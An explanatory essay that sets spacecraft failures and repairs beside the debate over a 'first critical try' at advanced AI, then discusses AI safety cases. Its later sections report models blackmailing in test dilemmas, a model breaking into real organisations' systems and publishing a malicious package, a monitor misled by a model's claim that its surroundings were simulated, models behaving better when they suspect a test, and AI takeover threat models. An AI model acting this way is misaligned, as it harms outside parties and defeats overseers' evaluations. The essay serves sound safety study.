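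Designers used a conic constant of −1.0139, with an uncertainty of 0.0005. The intended value was −1.0023, so the mirror was off by 0.0116, which had caused an error of about 0.4 wave. If the estimate was wrong by its full uncertainty, the corrected telescope would still have an error of about

0.4 × 0.0005 ÷ 0.0116 ≈ 0.017 wave

That is close to the 0.014 wave that Perkin-Elmer believed it had achieved in the first place.

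The rim of the main mirror was about 2 micrometres too low, and light crosses that gap on its way in and back out, so a corrective mirror has to shorten the path of light from the rim by about 4 micrometres. The corrective mirror sits where the optics form a small image of the main mirror, so that light from each zone of the main mirror lands on the matching zone of the corrector. If the image is off-centre, the errors no longer cancel. Burrows calculated that the sharpest images would require centring the small image to better than one percent of its diameter, or 0.2 millimetres for an image 2 centimetres wide.

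Astronauts from the shuttle Endeavour installed the new optics in December 1993. They replaced the main camera with one that had the correction built into its small mirrors. They also installed a unit called COSTAR, which placed small corrective mirrors in front of three other instruments.

The repair was possible because Hubble's designers had planned for visits by astronauts. The telescope orbited within reach of the shuttle and had handrails and a fitting for the shuttle's robotic arm. Its instruments were separate modules that astronauts could slide out and replace. NASA had begun building the new camera before launch, as a routine replacement. COSTAR took the place of a working photometer, so Hubble lost some scientific capability in the repair. If Webb's mirrors had been the wrong shape, NASA could not have sent astronauts 1.5 million kilometres to install new optics.

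### Huygens and the Doppler shift

ESA's Huygens probe travelled to Saturn's moon Titan on NASA's Cassini orbiter, which had to receive the probe's data and pass them on to Earth. Under the original plan, Cassini would have approached Titan at about 5.6 kilometres per second while Huygens descended by parachute. This motion causes a Doppler shift, which makes everything in the signal arrive faster by the same fraction:

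shift = relative speed ÷ speed of light = 5.6 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 19 parts per million

Engineers had allowed for the effect on the radio frequency, a change of about 38 kilohertz. But the data also arrive faster. Huygens sent 16,384 symbols per second, with two symbols for each bit of data. Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues (2005), in *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance*, add 5 to 6 parts per million for drift in the probe's clock, for a total of about 24. That amounts to

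16,384 × 0.000024 ≈ 0.4 extra symbols per second

A receiver that kept to the nominal rate would therefore fall a whole symbol behind every 2.5 seconds.

Cassini's receiver could adjust its timing. The ESA engineer Popken (2004) explains in *Model of Receiver Design Flaw* that it compared the incoming symbols with its own clock and corrected the clock by a fraction of the difference. That fraction was too small for Huygens. A stronger signal could make the problem worse, because above certain levels the receiver halved the fraction, and then halved it again. When the timing error grew too large, the receiver skipped a symbol, which disrupted the decoding of the data around it. Pérez-Ayúcar and colleagues put the potential loss at up to 80 to 90 percent of the data.

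The design came from radios that receive commands at no more than 2,000 bits per second, a rate at which the timing correction works well. Nobody re-examined the design for the much faster Huygens data. During development, engineers tested the receiver with a shifted radio frequency but not with a shifted data rate. Deutsch (2002) adds in *Resolving the Cassini/Huygens relay radio anomaly* that nobody tested the relay link comprehensively before the 1997 launch.

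Engineers found the flaw in February 2000, when they sent Cassini an imitation of the Huygens signal from Earth. Managers had at first rejected this test as unnecessary, according to ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response*. The receiver worked without a Doppler shift but lost data when engineers applied the expected shift to the whole signal, including its data rate. The Space Review reported that a simpler test with a plain radio tone would not have revealed the problem. Engineers then confirmed the flaw on the ground with engineering and spare models, according to ESA's *Huygens communications link enquiry board report* (2000). A prelaunch test on similar hardware could therefore have found the flaw if it had varied the data rate.

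Operators could not make the obvious repair, which was to change the timing setting, because the designers had fixed such settings in hardware. Operators could adjust them by command on the radio from which the receiver was derived, but the Huygens mission did not seem to need this flexibility. Popken writes that the fault would have been very easy to fix if the settings had been adjustable.

A joint ESA and NASA task force spent the first half of 2001 looking for alternatives. Adding strings of zeros to the data would have helped the receiver keep time by making the symbols change more often, but would have left less room for measurements. The task force found this and other options, such as a lower data rate, insufficient. ESA's Claudio Sollazzo recalled that the mission could not have been recovered without a dramatic change.

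The solution was to change Cassini's path. Only motion along the line between the two spacecraft shifts the signal noticeably:

shift = relative speed × cos(angle between the motion and that line) ÷ speed of light

Under the new plan, Cassini would pass Titan at a distance of about 60,000 kilometres, so much of its motion would be sideways as seen from Huygens. SpaceWar reported that Cassini would be approaching at only about 12,000 kilometres per hour when the transmission began. That speed (3.3 kilometres per second) would produce a Doppler shift of about 11 parts per million. The shift would fall to zero at Cassini's closest approach, around the time Huygens was likely to land. The new plan delayed the descent by seven weeks, to 14 January 2005, according to SpaceNews.

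The greater distance would weaken the signal, but the original plan had provided a much stronger signal than the link needed. Engineers now had to keep the signal below a maximum as well as above a minimum. They also switched Huygens on four hours early, because warming its clock slightly lowered the data rate.

Before relying on this plan, the team checked its model of the receiver in several more tests with Cassini in flight. During the descent, Cassini received all the data that Huygens sent on one of its two channels, and it kept receiving data from the surface for more than an hour. *Salvaging the Huygens-Mission from a Receiver Implementation-Flaw* (Popken, 2005) explains that Cassini received no data on the other channel because nobody had switched on an oscillator that the channel needed.

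Popken concluded that engineers should keep some ability to change equipment in flight, because its value in an unforeseen situation far outweighs the added complexity. That seems right for Huygens, but changes made in flight can also break a spacecraft.

### Viking 1's last update

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a planned 90-day mission and worked until November 1982. People have since cited its loss as an example in arguments about AI. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes the failure and the recovery attempts in detail.

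One of the Viking 1 lander's two receivers had already failed. The other was permanently connected to the main dish antenna, so the lander needed that dish both to receive commands and to send data. A stored program, meant to last until 1994, kept the dish pointed at Earth.

By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries had also lost much of their capacity, and reconditioning helped only briefly. After consulting battery experts, the team adopted a new charging routine, and a ground station in Australia sent the commands for it on 19 November. The lander's next scheduled transmission never arrived.

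Engineers first suspected a switch that disconnects equipment when the voltage drops. Within a week they found that the new battery settings had overwritten the data for pointing the antenna, so the lander was using battery-charging data to aim it. Any command to correct this had to reach the lander through the same antenna.

NASA had retired the computers that once sent Viking's commands automatically, so operators entered them by hand and checked the bits before transmission. This check could confirm that a station was sending what the engineers wrote, but not that the update was safe. To see the danger, someone had to notice that the new settings would go into memory already in use.

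The team still had a simulation of the lander, which they used to calculate where the overwritten data would point the dish. The dish would line up with Earth only by chance, on particular days. But the engineers calculated that it could receive a strong enough signal from outside its main beam, with 10 to 25 times the power needed (a margin of 10 to 14 decibels). They transmitted at about 80 kilowatts.

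Three early sets of recovery commands were invalid because operators had left out a required sequence of idle bits. The team later automated the process and sent 312 commands in a single session. In February 1983 it also tried driving the dish to the end of its range, in case the dish had stuck and its actual position no longer matched the one stored in the computer. None of these attempts restored contact.

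Earlier in 1982, the team had prepared for the loss of the last receiver by programming the lander to start transmitting on its own after about two months without commands. But these transmissions also went out through the dish. Engineers still planned to listen for one on 5 May, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), but nobody heard from the lander again.

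The overwritten data may not have been the only problem. If the calculated signal margin was correct, a working lander should have received at least some of the commands. Perhaps the dish was not in the position the simulation predicted, or low voltage had also shut down the computer. The engineers considered both possibilities but could not test either without a signal.

### Voyager 1's memory and thrusters

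Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the farthest spacecraft from Earth. In November 2023 it began sending unreadable data, although it still received commands and otherwise seemed to work normally. Engineers sent a command that prompted one of its computers to transmit its entire memory. This showed that the fault was in one chip holding about 3 percent of that memory, according to *NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft finally phones home after 5 months*.

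The failed chip on Voyager 1 held code for packaging data before transmission. Engineers could not repair the chip, and no single free space elsewhere was large enough for all the lost code. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes how they divided the code into sections, stored these in different places, and updated every reference to the old locations. They started with the code for engineering data, which they sent on 18 April 2024. A signal took 22.5 hours each way, and they received readable data on 20 April. They then moved the remaining code and restored normal science operations by June.

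Like Viking's engineers, the Voyager team was changing the memory of an old spacecraft that no one could physically repair. But the team moved the code for one function first and checked the result before continuing. Also, the affected code packaged data and did not control where the antenna pointed, so the spacecraft could probably still have received a correction after a mistake.

The 2025 thruster repair was riskier. Voyager 1 uses small thrusters to control its roll and keep a guide star in view, which helps it point its antenna at Earth. The primary roll thrusters had stopped working in 2004 after two heaters lost power, and the spacecraft had relied on the backups ever since. By 2025, residue was clogging the backups, and they could have failed as early as that autumn.

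Engineers re-examined the 2004 failure and suspected that an electrical disturbance had, in effect, flipped a switch in the heaters' power supply. To test this, they had to turn on the old thrusters and then try to restart the heaters. If the spacecraft drifted too far from its guide star before the heaters were working, the thrusters would fire automatically, and firing them cold could cause a small explosion. The team had little time, because the only antenna powerful enough to command the Voyagers was due to close for upgrades on 4 May.

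On 20 March, the team saw the heaters warm up within 20 minutes. The signal had taken more than 23 hours to arrive, so if the attempt had gone wrong, the team could not have intervened in time. Todd Barber, Voyager's propulsion lead, told NASA that it had been "a legitimate conclusion" to consider the thrusters dead. The 2004 team had a good backup, so it did not need to risk testing that conclusion.

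Voyager 1 may need another repair. On 14 November 2026, the team learned that it had again stopped sending data (NASA, 2026, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*), though it was still transmitting a strong radio signal. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, compared the problem to the 2023 fault and expected to solve it (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). NASA said on 27 November that the situation had not changed (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). The spacecraft is now so far away that a command and its reply take two days.

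### What a repair needs

Most repairs from Earth need a radio link, some spare capability on the spacecraft, and enough time before the fault does its damage. If the spacecraft has no suitable spare capability, someone has to bring new parts.

| Fault | Radio link | Spare capability | Time available | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble's mirror | Working | Nothing that could correct the mirror | Years | Shuttle astronauts |
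| Huygens's receiver on Cassini | Working | An adjustable flight path and excess signal strength | Almost five years | None |
| Viking 1's pointing data | Lost | No second working receiver | Months, with ageing batteries | None |
| Voyager 1's memory chip | Working | Free memory | No fixed deadline | None |
| Voyager 1's thrusters | Working | The thrusters abandoned in 2004 | Weeks | None |

The radio link deserves the most protection because without it engineers usually cannot use anything else on the spacecraft. A simple antenna that receives from many directions can preserve contact when the main dish points the wrong way. Viking 1 had such an antenna, but the receiver that could use it had failed.

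Engineers also have to know about a fault to repair it. Mars Polar Lander spent 11 months in flight with a working radio, and its touchdown software needed one extra line of code. The team could probably have sent a corrected version if anyone had found the error. The Huygens team had time for its repair because, nearly five years before the descent, it ran a test that had not been done before launch.

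Engineers on Earth cannot help a spacecraft once its landing has begun. A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planet is closest and more than 20 when it is farthest away. Even at the closest distance, a report from Curiosity and a reply would have taken 6 of the 7 minutes of its descent, leaving one minute to diagnose a fault and choose a command. Schiaparelli crashed about 40 seconds after its software released the parachute, before news of the release could have reached Earth.

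Huygens descended more slowly, over about two and a half hours, but that would not have helped either, because its radio link to Cassini ran only one way. Lakdawalla (2005) wrote that signals from Titan took 67 minutes to reach Earth, and that the first data relayed by Cassini were due about six hours after the probe entered the atmosphere. Huygens would have landed hours before then.

Spare equipment can still help during a landing, but only if the lander's software switches to it automatically. Engineers have to design and test that response in advance, so it is part of the original design rather than a repair. Schiaparelli's radar could have corrected the lander's false estimate of its orientation, but the software was not designed to use it for that.

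Automatic responses usually work differently on spacecraft that are not landing, because these spacecraft can pause and a lander falling towards Mars cannot. In October 2026, Voyager 1 fell silent for about two days, then resumed contact before engineers had sent any commands. They found it had switched to backup thrusters. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) explains that this kind of automatic response puts the spacecraft into a stable state and pauses normal operations, giving engineers time to find the cause.

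## The dispute over whether advanced AI gets only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses lost space probes to argue that humanity gets only one attempt at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of his critics agree that a failure with such an AI could be irreversible, but they disagree with him about how much people can learn before that point. Some also doubt that a single failure has to be fatal.

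### Yudkowsky's argument from space probes

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky starts with Viking 1, the Mars lander that engineers lost through a faulty software update. Its designers had foreseen that it might need changes after launch and had given it a radio link to receive them. Yudkowsky points out that the lander itself was still out of reach. The link only compensated for the distance, as wings compensate for an aeroplane's weight, and once it failed the engineers could do no more to save the lander than if it had never had one.

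He uses Mars Observer, a NASA orbiter that failed in 1993, to argue that a mission is still new even after ground tests. NASA knew the physics, had flown earlier probes and had vacuum chambers, but it still lost the spacecraft. He uses the fall of France in 1940 to argue that some failures end a project. France could lose many small fights without losing the war, but it could not go back and extend its border forts after the German army came through the Ardennes forest.

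AI developers have to move from experiments that can't kill everyone to an AI that could. Yudkowsky thinks this is a much larger step than moving from a test chamber to space, partly because physicists understood space far better than anyone understands the reasoning inside current AI models. He also argues that the safety of an experiment changes its result. An AI too weak to overpower humanity will work this out if it reasons correctly, so its good behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do if it were strong enough.

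Spacecraft engineers don't have this last problem, because a valve leaks at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching it. The size of the step is a weaker argument, since only some differences matter. A metal bracket on its way to Mars may be 200 million kilometres from the laboratory where engineers tested it, but the distance does not affect its strength. For AI, the important question is whether a system's motives, or the way it acts on them, would change once it could take over.

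### What happened to Mars Observer

Mars Observer launched on 25 September 1992. Controllers lost contact with it the following August, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) considered 59 possible failures and judged a burst pipe in the propulsion system the most probable.

The spacecraft's main engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. Helium from shared pipes pushed both liquids out of their tanks, and one-way valves were supposed to stop the oxidiser from flowing back into those pipes. The board thought some oxidiser had seeped through the valves during the eleven-month flight and condensed in the cold pipes. When small explosive charges opened the helium supply, the gas probably swept this oxidiser into the fuel line, where it ignited.

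The board calculated that burning about 20 milligrams of oxidiser could heat a centimetre of the titanium tube by 500 °C, leaving the metal with almost no strength. Later tests suggested that one to two grams had leaked, 50 to 100 times that amount. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, the escaping helium and fuel would have set the spacecraft spinning. Its automatic response to the spin would then have interrupted the stored commands, including the one to switch its transmitter back on.

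Operators had switched the transmitter off to protect it from the shock of the charges, so there are no data from the moment of failure. The board could not prove its explanation and still considered three others possible, including a short circuit. A separate JPL board reached the same general conclusions, according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*.

Yudkowsky gives roughly this account and calls it a best guess, but he says the explosion happened when the engine restarted. The spacecraft actually fell silent while pressurising its tanks, 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. This mistake does not affect his argument.

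His claim about testing is more important, and Mars Observer supports it less well than he suggests. Yudkowsky is right that a vacuum chamber would not have faithfully reproduced eleven months of leakage in weightlessness, but a much simpler test could have revealed the danger. After the loss, JPL tested identical valves on the ground and found what the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board called "a rather surprising amount of leakage". From these tests, which lasted days, the board estimated that even valves in good condition would leak a gram or two in eleven months. The explosion was harder to reproduce. Air Force researchers usually saw no surge in pressure when they mixed the two liquids in similar plumbing, though they could not imitate weightlessness.

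The project had accepted the valves because of their record on satellites in Earth orbit, where they did not have to hold back oxidiser for months in the cold. The board called this a "heritage trap". The board also found that nobody had checked the pressurisation system after assembly or independently verified and validated the software. Mars Observer is therefore poor evidence about the limits of careful testing.

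It is better evidence that people misjudge how far their experience applies, which is also part of Yudkowsky's argument, though he omits the detail that best supports it. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. JPL postponed this once it was clear that the spacecraft would not need large course corrections early on. The delay was a precaution learned from Viking, where leaking propellants had formed salts that damaged a pressure regulator. If the board was right about the cause, that precaution gave the oxidiser eleven months to collect in the pipes.

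### Learning nothing and learning too little

People in this debate often confuse three claims. One is that there will be a first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI system in conditions where a failure could not be undone. The second is that nobody can learn anything useful before that try. The third is that people can learn something useful before then, but not enough.

Yudkowsky believes that there will be a critical try and that people are on course to learn too little before it, but he denies ever claiming that they can learn nothing. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), accused him in 2022 of conflating the claim that there will be a critical try with the claim that people can't learn before it. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error, as they do in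 ordinary engineering. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, suggested that AI systems may begin trying to deceive people before they are good at it, in which case developers could catch the early attempts and learn from them.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought such replies missed the point. If someone asks whether a gallery will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, explaining that selling paintings brings in money does not answer the question. The objection is fair against anyone who thinks the possibility of learning from weaker systems refutes Yudkowsky. But another commenter reread the 2022 list of arguments that Christiano and Marks had been answering, and found it extremely negative about what people could learn from weaker systems. He considered Christiano's wording a mild exaggeration and Marks's criticism accurate.

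In the same discussion, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of irreversible catastrophe, but that preparation with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. This preparation includes alignment research, stronger defences in the wider world, and having the weaker AIs do useful safety work. How much it helps depends on the time available, how well people use that time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complained that Yudkowsky often describes ways this work could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

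### Whether a critical try has to happen

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a critical try is not alarming unless failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because anyone who swallows a deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, generally by practising in conditions that are similar enough to learn from but have lower stakes. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice may not be possible, and that this claim needs its own argument.

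He places the critical try at the point where AI systems could first disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people depend on the systems not trying. There is more than one way to reach that point:

| What could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of the chances of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | Possible to avoid, and worth working towards |
| Several AI systems working together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
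| Many AI systems seeking power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
| The same over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to correct each case |

If no single system can take over, one with bad motives could try and fail, and people could learn from the attempt. As with Webb's duplicate circuits, this protection depends on the systems not sharing a flaw. Suppose ten AI systems each have a 10 percent chance of joining a takeover. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten join is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is 10 percent.

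Yudkowsky replies that using AI systems to restrain one another is still part of the single attempt, since everyone dies if the whole scheme fails. He also expects superintelligent systems to make a deal with one another that leaves people out. He is right that the whole scheme could fail. But Carlsmith also asks whether the failure of one system would be fatal, and a world that can survive such failures has more chances to learn.

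Some commenters noted that an AI planning a takeover would also face a one-shot problem, because it could not rehearse either. This might make a takeover fail, but an AI that failed without anyone noticing could try again, and so could a later model. People could not recover from a single successful takeover.

### How much carries over from weaker systems

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats "first" as a matter of degree. If ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts to the International Space Station and back, the eleventh flight is hardly a first try, even with a new crew. The first rocket to reach orbit was much closer to a first try. Kokotajlo expects the critical uses of AI to be more like that rocket, because the systems will probably differ from earlier ones in design and training. They may also recognise tests, as some current models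 do, and their views may change as they encounter new ideas after deployment.

He also expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. With one critical try and ordinary human overoptimism, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. The chance of succeeding at two independent tries would be (2/3)², or about 44 percent.

That calculation assumes that the second try is as risky as the first. In an invented example where every generation of AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving ten generations is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, the chance is about 81 percent, and further generations hardly lower it. Marks's argument gives reasons why the risk might fall like this. Yudkowsky's implies that the risk jumps when AI becomes able to overpower humanity,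 even if earlier generations were safe.

One critic in the discussion called this a quantitative disagreement about how much carries over, and said Yudkowsky had offered nothing that could settle it. That seems right, because Yudkowsky's examples show that people with a lot of experience can still be badly wrong about a new situation, but they don't show how often this happens or how wrong people will be about AI.

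Another commenter, closer to Yudkowsky's view, imagined physicists worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not make the full-sized bomb safe. He argued that people who rely on gradual progress should explain how the early steps make the later ones safer. The small bombs could help if physicists used them to check a calculation of how burning air gains and loses heat, but physicists would learn very little just from seeing that the air had not caught fire. By the same reasoning, a long record of AI systems behaving well is weak evidence without some understanding of why they did.

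Yudkowsky's critics have another argument, which depends less on findings from weak systems applying to stronger ones. If a dangerous tendency appears early, researchers can study it in weak systems. If it appears late, earlier systems without it can do much of the safety research. But if the tendency appears early and stays hidden, researchers would be trusting systems that already had it. Yudkowsky did not discuss using earlier systems for safety research in his essay, and a largely sympathetic reader complained about the omission. In a later comment, Yudkowsky wrote that a data centre full of AI geniuses might not be able to align a more powerful successor. He would count it as a victory if they could stabilise the world and recognise that they could not align the successor.

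### One mission and a series of missions

Each spacecraft in this dispute had only one attempt, but the space programmes behind them could try again. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the loss of Mars Observer was final for the people who had staked their careers on it, but not for humanity. NASA could investigate the loss and build another spacecraft. Many of its best precautions came from such failures, including the independent optical checks that Webb's engineers adopted because of Hubble's flawed mirror.

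Small satellites show the same pattern. According to a former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay, about half of the CubeSats launched through about 2009 never made contact or failed within days. The proportion later fell to about 20 percent. He thinks it fell mainly because a few serious companies launched many copies of their satellites, and other teams could buy parts of a type that had already flown.

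Yudkowsky thinks this difference makes the outlook for AI worse, because humanity as a whole would be like a single mission, with nobody left to investigate a failure. Even the comparison with NASA may be too optimistic, because NASA's methods would be much weaker if it had never lost a spacecraft.

His critics can answer that AI development is also a series of attempts, in which people survive the failures of each weaker model and learn from them. But Mars Polar Lander failed at Mars, in the conditions that the next lander would face, whereas a weak AI fails in conditions where it could not have overpowered anyone. To learn from a comparable failure, people would have to survive the failure of a very powerful AI. Carlsmith hopes to make that possible by ensuring that no single system can take over.

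Even a series of missions does not guarantee that people learn quickly. In 1993 the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board concluded that the spacecraft should have kept transmitting during critical events. Mars Polar Lander still descended without transmitting six years later, as did Beagle 2 in 2003.

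## Piecewise assurance for AI deployments that cannot be rehearsed

AI developers already argue from separate pieces of evidence that a model is safe to use, much as spacecraft engineers argue that a lander will work. Both use decomposition-based assurance, arguing that a whole will work from evidence about its parts, their interfaces and a model of their surroundings. Its assumptions hold fairly well for spacecraft but much less well for current AI models. Several of the engineers' methods are still useful for AI, but they can't yet justify the same confidence in a deployment whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

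### Five assumptions behind the spacecraft argument

Engineers who test a spacecraft in pieces rely on five assumptions. The first four have each failed at least once.

| Assumption | A case where it failed |
|---|---|
| Parts behave in flight as they did in tests | A NASA test parachute survived a rocket sled, then tore at supersonic speed |
| Engineers know what passes between the parts | Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators received thruster data in the wrong units |
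| A checked model covers the surroundings and conditions | Schiaparelli's simulator left out the parachute's real motion |
| Known laws say how the parts combine | Engineers could not calculate from small samples where Orion's heat shield would lose pieces |
| Hardware does not behave differently because someone is testing it | None of the spacecraft in these chapters |

Piecewise assurance depends heavily on the fourth assumption. Curiosity's engineers could combine separate tests in one simulation because the parachute, the engines and the falling rover all obey the same laws of motion.

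### How a safety case divides a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram that leads from one broad claim, through narrower claims, to test results and other evidence.

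Feakins and colleagues sketch one for an advanced AI system. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. They divide this claim by hazard, with examples such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Each hazard needs evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways of combining the pieces. In a layered argument, data, model and human oversight each meet their own acceptance criteria, and together they make the system safe. In a barrier argument, a second safeguard catches what the first one misses, as when people review what an automatic filter has let through. Mars Polar Lander shows the weakness of layered arguments, since its legs and its software could each pass their own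 tests and still fail together. Barrier arguments work only if the safeguards don't share a weakness.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long argument of this kind in August, its *Risk Report* (2026). The report supports its conclusion about misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) with eight main claims, including that harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur.

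The first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, matters most because several of the others rely on it. If a model could evade monitoring, the absence of observed sabotage would be weak evidence that there was none. The eight claims are therefore not independent of one another. Anthropic lists the possibility that the first claim is wrong among the report's limitations.

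Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases concentrate too much on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. They also object to writing separate cases for stages such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), because the stages affect one another. They can't be objecting to all division, since their own diagram divides the argument by hazard and by stage. But their objection is a good reason to check the connections between the pieces as carefully as the pieces themselves.

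### What counts as a part

Engineers can remove a gyroscope from a spacecraft and test it alone. Developers can test access controls and other equipment around a language model in the same way, but the model itself is a single trained network, so they cannot isolate its honesty and test that separately. Instead, they mostly divide the model's testing by kind of situation, observing how it behaves in some kinds and inferring how it will behave in others.

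AI developers have a large advantage over spacecraft engineers because they can run a model thousands of times without wearing it out, while Webb's sunshield could survive only a few unfoldings. The copy that passes the tests is also identical to the copy that customers use. However, the tests support conclusions only about situations similar to the tested ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that this similarity can be very narrow. The study used fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set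 of them to about 1 percent.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Perkin-Elmer's opticians had a similar problem when they used the same instrument to guide the polishing of Hubble's mirror and to check the result. That instrument was faulty from the start, however, while the dilemmas were a reasonable test until researchers trained a model on close copies of them. After that, a good score was little evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

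Training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked better. The model reached the same test score with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it also did better in a broader assessment. Webb's engineers followed the same principle when they checked its mirrors with independent equipment.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Anthropic regularly tests whether its models can break into computer systems, using fictional targets built by an outside partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a model's instructions incorrectly stated that it had no internet access, and the model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

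In its first account, quoted by Willison (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. As with the units on Mars Climate Orbiter, two organisations had different beliefs about the interface between their work. Trying to reach an outside address from inside each test environment would probably have exposed the error in minutes.

The open connection doesn't explain why the models attacked real systems, and Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. This is a failure of the third assumption, and it will be hard to prevent. Curiosity's engineers could list the hundreds of inputs varied in their landing simulation, but nobody can list everything that people, websites and other AI systems might present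 to a general-purpose model. Some people will also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, whereas nobody chooses the conditions on Mars to make a landing fail.

Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures allow a rough comparison of the models, but they are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise.

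### Why separate results don't add up

No equations predict how a model, its tools and its monitors will behave together. After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews records of other models' work, would have detected three of them. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When investigators removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

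Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, the monitor detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A monitor's success with one model may therefore be weak evidence of how it will do with the next. On these figures, two monitors, one that saw the reasoning and one that didn't, would between them have flagged all three incidents. Kodak had the same advantage when it checked its mirror with two differently built instruments.

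### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, undermines the fifth assumption. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

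Considering this possibility is not the same as believing it, or as behaving differently because of it. But an invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of audits, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be

0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent

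That is one twenty-fifth of the true rate, and running more audits would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

Researchers have little evidence about the size of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a quick experiment in which models could cheat on a task. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour reduced its cheating from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, the same sentence made little difference (57 to 53 percent). The result is tentative and comes from one kind of task, but a factor of nearly five is much larger than the safety factors of 1.4 or 2 that spacecraft engineers commonly use.

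Anthropic measures how often awareness of being tested seems to influence its models. In 43 percent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with tools for examining the model's internal workings linked this awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

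AI evaluators don't yet know which way a model's suspicion that it is being tested biases the result. The model might behave better to pass the test, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that the situation was fake. By contrast, engineers who test a boom on cables know that friction usually makes the test harder than the flight, so a pass is reassuring.

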